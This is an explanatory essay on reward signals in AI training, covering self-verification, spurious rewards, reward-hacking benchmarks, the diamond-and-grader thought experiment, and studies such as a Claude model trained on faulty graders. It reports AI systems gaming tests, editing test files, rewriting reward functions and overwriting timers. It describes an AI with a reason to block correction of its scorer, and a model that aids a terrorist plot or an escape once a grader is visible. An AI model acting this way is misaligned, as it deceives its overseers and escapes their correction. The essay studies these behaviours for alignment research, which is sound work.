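To compare external and intrinsic rewards, He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote a solution, the researchers gave it the rules in a second prompt and asked whether the solution obeyed them. They used the model's verdict, True or False, as the reward. They also trained models on a confidence reward (the average log probability of a solution's tokens) and on whether the solution actually obeyed the rules.

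Self-verification produced much higher accuracy than the confidence reward for both models. He and colleagues also tracked reward accuracy, the share of solutions on which the model's verdict matched the true result. It dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. They interpret the drop as the policy trying to exploit the verifier, and the recovery as a sign that it was actually learning to solve puzzles.

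A coin toss would achieve a reward accuracy of 0.5. Reward accuracy also depends on how good the policy is. A verifier that accepted everything would be right about 30% of the time if the policy solved 30% of the puzzles, and 60% of the time if it solved 60%. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the model became better at checking. But the policy could not have learned anything from such a verifier, because the training algorithm learns only from differences between the rewards for solutions to the same puzzle, so some of the verdicts were probably informative.

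He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because it exploits the difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking a solution. Yet they also describe external checks as "entirely independent of the model's internal state", which self-verification is not. Unlike checking with a calculator, it depends on the model and on how the prompt is worded, as a further experiment shows. They tried two verification prompts with nearly the same rules, but the second also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject empty answers. The smaller base model learned successfully only with the second prompt, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both, rising from above 60% accuracy to over 80%.

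By the definitions above, this is an intrinsic reward for a task with an independent target. The rules of Countdown determine which solutions are correct, but the evidence that a solution is correct comes from the model, and training the model to solve puzzles also changes the model that checks them. Majority voting on maths problems has the same structure. The advantage of self-verification is that a model's mistakes in checking may differ from its mistakes in solving. A model that fails to find 3 × 5 + 7 may still work out that it equals 22.

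That is a good reason to prefer self-verification to a confidence reward. But neither is necessary for Countdown, because a short program can compute the true reward. Self-verification would be most useful on tasks that no program can check, and success at arithmetic is weak evidence that a model can reliably check an essay or a business plan.

### Gains from random rewards

The Countdown experiment did not include a random reward for comparison. Such a control is useful because random rewards can also improve a model's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 percentage points. It rose by about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers and by about 24 when they rewarded only wrong answers. The random and wrong-answer rewards often did not help Llama models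 or OLMo, an open model family.

A random reward should have no effect on average, because it favours every answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a detail of the training algorithm. To keep training stable, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability in an update once it has grown by, say, 20%. A token with a probability of 10% reaches that limit at 12%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so it never applies. On balance, random rewards so trained make likely tokens more likely, which is a form of sharpening. When the researchers removed the clipping, the random reward no longer produced reliable gains.

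Sharpening helped this Qwen model because it already often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and answers that contained code were more accurate. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

A later explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, correct rewards improved the model and random ones did not. Work cited by He and colleagues traces the early gains from intrinsic rewards to learning to give answers in the expected format.

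These explanations are compatible, and under all of them a model can improve without the reward providing information about which answers were right. A rising test score is therefore not enough to show that a reward tracks correctness. The confidence reward in the Countdown experiment is a partial control because it also sharpens the model. Self-verification did much better, so sharpening alone probably doesn't explain its success, but a random reward would have tested this more directly.

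### Passing the check without doing the task

The leap-year program that lists only 2000 and 2024 is a simple case of reward hacking against an external check. A benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents exploit such loopholes instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports these rates:

| Model | Reward hacking rate |
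|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models may not mean much, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

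TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that reward hacking often starts in training, when models earn rewards for passing checks and learn to skip the work. Rogero also writes that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit. The cheating rates come from finished models, so they cannot show how much of the cheating each model learned from external checks rather than elsewhere.

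Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, since agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. Ordinary work may offer fewer or less obvious loopholes than the benchmark, so these figures illustrate how small risks add up and are not forecasts.

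Rates of reward hacking also vary with the choice of tasks and models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from data left near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

Adding more tests may not be the best way to detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the expected outputs into their programs or edit the test files. The researchers used hidden tests, a model judge and a detector for edited files to look for cheating, and compared the results with human review. The model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

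This may be because a failed hidden test shows only that a program is wrong, and honest attempts are often wrong too. Anyone who reads a leap-year program that just lists two years can see that it is not an honest attempt. Here a learned model's judgments supplied information that running the code did not, though the researchers could trust them only because they had compared them with human judgments.

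### Storage space as a reward

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Survival is the Only Reward* that learned judges should not be used in the training loop at all. They argue that a model training on its own output cannot reliably tell good data from bad, and that adding a second model as a checker does not solve this, because the two tend to fall into reward hacking through "tacit cooperation". In their view, the selection should instead come from an environment. It must be external to the model's internal representations, follow from the consequences of the model's actions, and be difficult or counterproductive to manipulate.

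In their experiment, a small Qwen model wrote and ran code in a simulated network of computers to try to free up storage space. The researchers kept the attempts that produced a net gain in space, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new model. In one series, the average gain in separate test runs rose from 5.2 gigabytes to 18.1 after one round of training. It stayed between 20 and 22 gigabytes in most later rounds and was 25.6 after twelve.

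The environment supplied information that the model lacked. If a script looked sophisticated but crashed, it freed no space, so it did not enter the training data, whatever the model or any judge would have thought of it.

Dodgson and colleagues say that their design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy. They equate gaining storage space with surviving, because the space can hold copies of an agent and its training data. But the agents continued from one round to the next because the researchers retrained and restarted them. Storage space was also a reward that people had designed, much like points in a game. The researchers chose it as the measure, named it as the goal in the system prompt, and decided that attempts with a net gain should become training data.

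The environment also could not show whether freeing the space was a good idea. Each simulated network stayed in use until the agent had taken over all the space it could or had broken the network so badly that it no longer worked. The owner of a real network would call the second outcome reward hacking, but it doesn't count as hacking here because the target is only the space gained.

If an agent's only target is free disk space, reward hacking is ruled out, but only because the target ignores whether people wanted the space freed in this way. This resembles a reward model whose target is its own score, where no rating can be wrong. However, the agent can be mistaken about how much space it has freed, and measuring the disk can correct it, so the target is independent of anyone's ratings.

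The experiment also does not test the argument against second models. Its three series of models differed in which earlier data they trained on, but a fair test would need a series trained on data selected by a learned checker.

### A reward model trained on outcomes

A system described by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, comes closer to such a test, because it trains a reward model alongside the policy. The policy is an agent that carries out a task in many steps. The outcome $O$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. The reward model also judges each step $m$ times, normally three, and each vote $S_j$ is 1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The reward for the step is

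$$R=O+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is normally 1. The policy trains on $R$, and each of the reward model's votes earns $R\times S_j$.

Suppose an attempt fails, but two of the three votes on one of its steps were favourable. With $\lambda=1$, the step's reward is −1 + 1/3, or −2/3. Each favourable vote then receives −2/3 and the unfavourable one receives 2/3, so the reward model learns to be more critical of such steps. The votes can never reverse the sign of the outcome when $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=4$, the same votes would give the step a reward of 1/3, and the favourable ones would receive a higher reward than the unfavourable one despite the failure.

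Even with $\lambda=1$, the outcome cannot correct every mistake. The algorithm adjusts the reward model by comparing the votes on each step. If all three votes are the same, they receive the same reward, and the reward model learns nothing from that step even if they are all wrong. A single outcome also covers the whole attempt, so a sensible step in a failed attempt can receive a penalty.

The system changes the tasks as well. If the policy succeeds on a task more than 80% of the time or less than 20%, a language model rewrites the task to make it harder or easier, using the reward model's criticisms. The table shows results for AlfWorld, a text-based game of household tasks:

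| What changes during training | Policy succeeds | Reward model judges steps correctly | Reward model predicts outcomes correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| Policy | 51.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| Policy and reward model | 55.6% | 52.4% | 61.1% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 60.2% | 56.4% | 62.5% |

The success rates and outcome predictions have an external standard, since the game determines whether an attempt succeeded. A stronger language model judged the quality of single steps by majority verdict, so that column partly measures agreement between models. The reward model's outcome predictions improved by only about three percentage points, but training it still improved the policy.

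In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the improved reward model's step scores alone. It did better than a policy trained on outcomes alone, perhaps because a score for every step contains more detail than one verdict on a long attempt. People usually have to write scripts to check the outcomes of desktop computer tasks, so a reward model that replaced those scripts could save a lot of work. But this reward model had learned from outcomes, so information from the external checks still reached the policy indirectly.

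The results count against the claim that a policy and a learned judge will fall into reward hacking together, because in these runs both improved by a standard that neither controlled. The results are consistent with a weaker version of Dodgson and colleagues' argument, in which some of the information has to come from outside the models but the environment does not have to do all the selecting. They do not show how long a reward model stays reliable once outcomes are no longer available. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that develop together may adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

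For programming tasks, the reward model in RLAnything writes unit tests, which again raises the question of how much the tests cover. On one benchmark, LiveBench, the share of the reward model's tests that were correct rose from 27.8% to 78.9%, and the policy's coding accuracy rose from 31.3% to 43.2%. To decide during training whether a new test is correct, RLAnything collects the policy's programs that pass all the tests supplied with the task. If all of these programs pass the new test, it counts as correct and earns a point for each of the policy's other programs that fails it.

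A reward model trained this way can learn to write tests that catch more faulty programs, but the supplied tests still determine which programs count as correct. Suppose those tests cover only the years 2000, 2023 and 2024, and one of the policy's programs accepts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. That program passes the supplied tests, so it counts as correct. If a new test expects "no" for 1900, the program fails it, and the system would class the test as faulty and never give it a positive reward, even though the test catches an error that the supplied tests miss.

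## Valuing diamonds or valuing a grader's verdict on diamonds

An external check determines which programs earn a reward, but not which goal the policy learns. A policy whose programs pass their tests might be pursuing working code or a passing grade. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as only working code passes, but they lead to different behaviour once the policy can pass in some other way.

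Researchers often discuss this difference using a thought experiment about an AI whose designers want it to make diamonds. A diamond is carbon atoms arranged in a particular crystal structure, so the definition doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. But it is unclear whether the AI would pursue diamonds or only favourable verdicts about them.

### Make a diamond or alter the scorer

Suppose the AI has a scorer that gives one point per diamond. The AI can make a diamond or alter the scorer to report 100 points.

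Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner, as textbooks define it, acts to maximise the rewards it expects to observe, so it compares futures only by the rewards in them. Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, contrasts such agents with agents that assess future plans using their current utility function, which is the function that now assigns a value to each outcome. The two kinds of agent choose their actions by different rules:

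$$a_{\text{reward}}=\arg\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U_s(s),\qquad a_{\text{current}}=\arg\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U_{\text{now}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a future that the action $a$ might lead to, $U_s$ is the scorer as it would be in that future, and $U_{\text{now}}$ is the scorer as it is today.

| | Make a diamond | Alter the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| New diamonds | 1 | 0 |
| Points the scorer will report | 1 | 100 |
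| Points according to today's scorer | 1 | 0 |

The reward-maximising agent alters the scorer because it compares 1 with 100, while the current-utility agent makes the diamond because it compares 1 with 0. The current-utility agent can predict just as well that the altered scorer would report 100, but it doesn't use this prediction in its calculation.

Researchers call an agent's takeover of its own reward signal wireheading, a term that comes from experiments with wires in the brain's reward centres. The agent that stepped on both switches in Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds grid was wireheading. Demski compares the difference between the two designs to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. The sentence "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word, while "Paris has two million inhabitants" uses it to talk about the city. Similarly, the reward-maximising agent seeks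 a high score from whatever ends up in the place labelled "scorer", while the current-utility agent uses the scorer to think about diamonds.

Dewey also allowed the agent to be unsure which utility function is right. The agent then weights each candidate function by its probability, given the evidence. If there is a 70% chance that the designers want diamonds and a 30% chance that they want sapphires, a plan for ten diamonds is worth 7 and a plan for ten sapphires is worth 3. The agent gains nothing by altering the scorer unless doing so also shifts these probabilities, which is the danger in the career-advice example.

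### Errors in the current function

A current-utility agent has no reason to tamper with its scorer, but that doesn't help if the scorer is wrong. Suppose the scorer also counts cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation, as diamond, and the AI can make either ten imitations or one real diamond a day. It makes the imitations, for 10 points. If the designers corrected the scorer, the AI would switch to making one real diamond a day, which is worth only 1 point on the current scorer. The AI judges any change to the scorer by the current scorer's points, which is why it doesn't tamper and also why it has a reason to prevent the correction.

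The utility function may also be defined over the wrong things. Demski describes an AI that learns from labelled examples how to build bridges. If its utility function takes camera images as input, the AI can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Designers can add examples with a television in front of the camera and label them as failures, but they cannot foresee every such trick, especially if the AI keeps learning while the function stays fixed.

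Designers can instead define the function over the AI's model of the world. The AI first learns to predict what happens around it, without regard to any goal. It then learns which physical situations count as a bridge. Such an AI could reject the video for the right reason, because playing it does not put a bridge across the river. If the AI's understanding of physics later improves, the designers can refit the function to the same examples.

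However, people had to label those examples, so the AI could learn that "a bridge" means "a situation that people labelled as a bridge in this training set". If the labellers made two mistakes in 100 examples, this label-based concept would match all 100 labels, while the intended concept would match only 98. More examples of failures cannot rule out the label-based concept, because it predicts whatever label people give.

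The choice between quality and labels as a reward model's target also arises inside the agent. Demski tentatively proposes having people classify imaginary examples on which the two concepts give different answers, such as a bridge in a world without labellers. But people can do this only if the AI can present the possibilities in its model in a form they understand, which Demski considers a difficult problem in itself.

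### Searching for the grader's mistakes

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's goal is a high evaluation. He called this grader optimization. It differs from wireheading because the actor doesn't need to tamper with the grader. For example, the grader could be Albert Einstein's hypothetical opinion of a plan after long thought. Nobody can tamper with that, but an actor could still look for plans that Einstein would overrate.

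Suppose the best honest plan would produce 1,000 diamonds, and the grader estimates this correctly. Another plan would produce none, but its description contains a subtle mistake that leads the grader to expect a million. An actor whose goal is a high evaluation chooses the second plan, and the better it searches, the more likely it is to find such a plan. Best-of-*n* sampling similarly exploited errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies, although the policy there had no such goal.

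Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother whose child is neglecting school. In one version, she makes the child care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, so he gains by finding ways to impress her without working. In the other, she makes him care about working hard. When his friends start discussing a video game before class, he expects it to distract him during maths, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He has compared some options, but he isn't looking for the plan that he or his mother would rate highest.

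Turner therefore objects to grader optimization, not to evaluating plans or grading an AI during training. Choosing the most enjoyable of five ideas for an afternoon is ordinary planning, whereas devoting your life to finding the plan you would rate as most enjoyable is grader optimization. Similarly, a trainer can reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond without giving it the goal of being rewarded.

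Turner argues that pursuing a grader's evaluations differs from pursuing an ordinary imperfect goal, even if all goals are slightly wrong. He imagines two people obsessed with diamonds, one with pink ones and the other with white ones. Their goals differ, but if both became superintelligent, both would make diamonds. He thinks an AI that pursued high evaluations of diamonds would not make diamonds, because the plans with the highest evaluations would be the ones that fooled the grader.

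In a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that an agent's values guide its search and are not what the search tries to maximise, so they can have weak spots without the agent looking for them. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid situations likely to mislead it, since it would then get less of what it values. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter.

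### Impure diamonds

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a learned concept of diamonds has the same weakness as a grader. Suppose an AI that values diamonds discovers a process that saves energy but adds some impurities. Across fleets of factories, even a 0.001% saving is enormous, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. If its concept wrongly includes some stones that are too impure, the search for savings will lead it to make those stones. The chemical definition does not settle how much impurity is acceptable, since natural diamonds contain impurities too.

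Turner answered that both agents can make mistakes, but only the grader optimizer seeks them out. Another commenter, who took his side, suggested that the diamond-valuing AI could respond to the impurities by looking for savings that don't affect purity. Or it could accept stones that are 99.9% pure, but only after finding a way to commit itself to never lowering the threshold, because it can foresee that a series of small concessions would end in stones it does not now count as diamonds. A grader optimizer has no such reason for caution, because glass serves its purposes as well as diamond does if the grader accepts it.

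Shah also asked how the AI would come to value diamonds. During training, it might put a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and trainers who mistook the picture for real diamonds would reward it. The AI might then learn to value pictures of diamonds, and pursue them as relentlessly as another AI would pursue high evaluations. To prevent this, trainers must judge the AI's behaviour accurately. If they could do that, Shah argued, they would already have a reliable grader. Such a grader only needs to be good enough that the actor cannot exploit its remaining errors. It could also examine the reasoning behind a plan. It is hard to tell the purpose of a bare instruction to synthesise a particular DNA sequence, but the steps that led to the instruction may reveal it.

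Turner replied that values can be imperfect without being disastrous. An AI that lost its habit of adapting plans to include more diamonds would miss some opportunities but would not create a world without diamonds. Shah accepted this but said it didn't address his worry, which was about a wrong value, such as liking pictures or any transparent rock.

Much of the disagreement is about how accurate the trainers have to be. Shah conceded that an 80% solution to the problem of judging plans might be enough to instil a value, while a grader that a capable actor is trying to exploit might need more than 99%. If so, Turner's design would have a real advantage. Neither figure comes from an experiment, and the picture example shows that a single kind of mistake can matter a great deal if trainers make it consistently.

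One clear benefit of a grader is that designers can postpone deciding what the AI should value. Designers who want an AI to value diamonds have to choose diamonds before they train it, but an evaluator who is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give the highest rating to a plan that helps settle the question. The commenter on Turner's side pointed out that designers don't need to be able to define the value precisely. Human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip even though nobody had written down what a backflip is. But the trainers knew they wanted a backflip and not a cartwheel, which was Shah's point.

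By the end of the exchange, the commenter still found valuing diamonds more promising but agreed this was not obvious. Shah preferred graders for work such as helping people find out what they want. The diamond example favours Turner in this respect, because its designers already know what they want. If the target is what people would prefer on reflection, designers would have to instil a value they cannot yet describe.

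### Does training produce reward-seekers?

Whether grader optimization is a practical danger depends on what goals training produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not normally produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

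His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. The robot was processing the trash and the bin, so it becomes better at dealing with trash. If it later learns what the button does, pressing it would serve none of the goals that training has strengthened. Pressing it would also change those goals, so a robot that cares about clearing trash has a reason not to press it.

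Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that value reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success but people don't treat it as their overriding goal. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward by reaching the only red object in a room, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case from a video game, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. A diamond AI could similarly end up valuing something that happened to coincide with diamonds and the grader's verdict, rather than either of them.

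Turner limited his argument to simple training algorithms that do not plan. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that such an algorithm can still produce a network that plans. For example, a network that learns to change its choice after five failures in a row might internally be estimating the probability that the better option has switched, and choosing whatever maximises its expected reward. This shows that a network can maximise something that the training algorithm does not represent. It does not show whether the network's goal is the reward or success in the game, because the two always coincide in this example.

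In 2025, after many reports of language models cheating on tests, Turner argued that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. In reward optimization, the AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the function that calculates it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to earn reward, for instance by writing the expected test outputs into its program. Turner described the observed cases as almost entirely specification gaming, so high cheating rates on benchmarks do not by themselves show that models pursue reward for its own sake.

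The distinction is not always sharp. One commenter described an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. Another classed the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. By that standard, an AI could corrupt every measurement its scorer relies on without counting as a reward optimizer, though the result for the owner of a diamond factory would be the same.

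As evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that led Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude edited it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but an AI can also choose its actions to please the grader without editing its reward function. Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for that.

He also withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent learns about reward too late for it to become the main goal. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning about reward that they already do. He now considers reward optimization more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

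### A Claude model trained on faulty graders

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training environments they could find, to see what faulty graders do to a model. The concern was that malformed or impossible tasks mainly teach a model to cheat. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated and hacked in dozens of examples, including a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

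On safety tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

Earlier work suggested that the change would be more general. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to recommend theft and dangerous drug use. The effect did not appear when the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. Hacker Opus may likewise have learned to treat cheating as appropriate in one kind of situation, though this is a guess.

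The results suggest that Hacker Opus responds to the prospect of a grade, and not just to opportunities for tricks it has practised. Adding a grader changed the model's answer to a request about a terrorist plot, where a trick like writing expected outputs into a program would be no help. This counts against treating its behaviour as pure specification gaming. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws.

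The experiment does not show that the model values reward above everything else. Turner's definition requires the model to choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. When no grader is present, the model loses no reward by refusing to help a terrorist, so even a pure reward-seeker could refuse. The results would also fit a model with one set of habits for tests and another for all other situations.

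*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports a related effect in a model that nobody had deliberately trained on faulty graders. The researchers measured the difference in Qwen3.6-27B's internal activity between prompts announcing automated grading and prompts announcing a human evaluator. Adding this difference to the model's activity during safety tests changed how it behaved on those covering violent actions, falsehoods and reward hacking. The researchers were fairly confident of the effect but unsure how to interpret it. Adding an artificial signal may disturb more than the model's beliefs about who is grading.

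A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. OpenAI found that, during parts of their training, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen. Turner warns that such remarks are ambiguous, because a model that writes about getting a higher reward may mean only that it wants to do the task well, or may be repeating what it has read about AI.

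In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, Nostalgebraist argues that the flaws people see in everyday use are mostly habits left over from training, where they were useful. For example, a model keeps writing in an attention-grabbing style even after the user has asked it to stop, which an agent trying to please its evaluator would hardly do. A commenter called this view empirically wrong and said evidence against it was accumulating across models. The two positions are easier to reconcile if habits explain the writing style and something closer to goal-seeking explains elaborate cheating on graded tasks.

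Højmark and colleagues try to measure the goal-seeking part directly. They define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. This includes models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. The researchers give models contrasting beliefs about what graders reward and check whether behaviour follows the belief. A helpful model's behaviour might also follow it, if the model took the grader's preferences as information about what users want. The test is therefore clearest when the grader rewards something that users plainly do not want. In the diamond example, an AI that valued diamonds would make no glass, whether it believed that graders accept glass or reject it.
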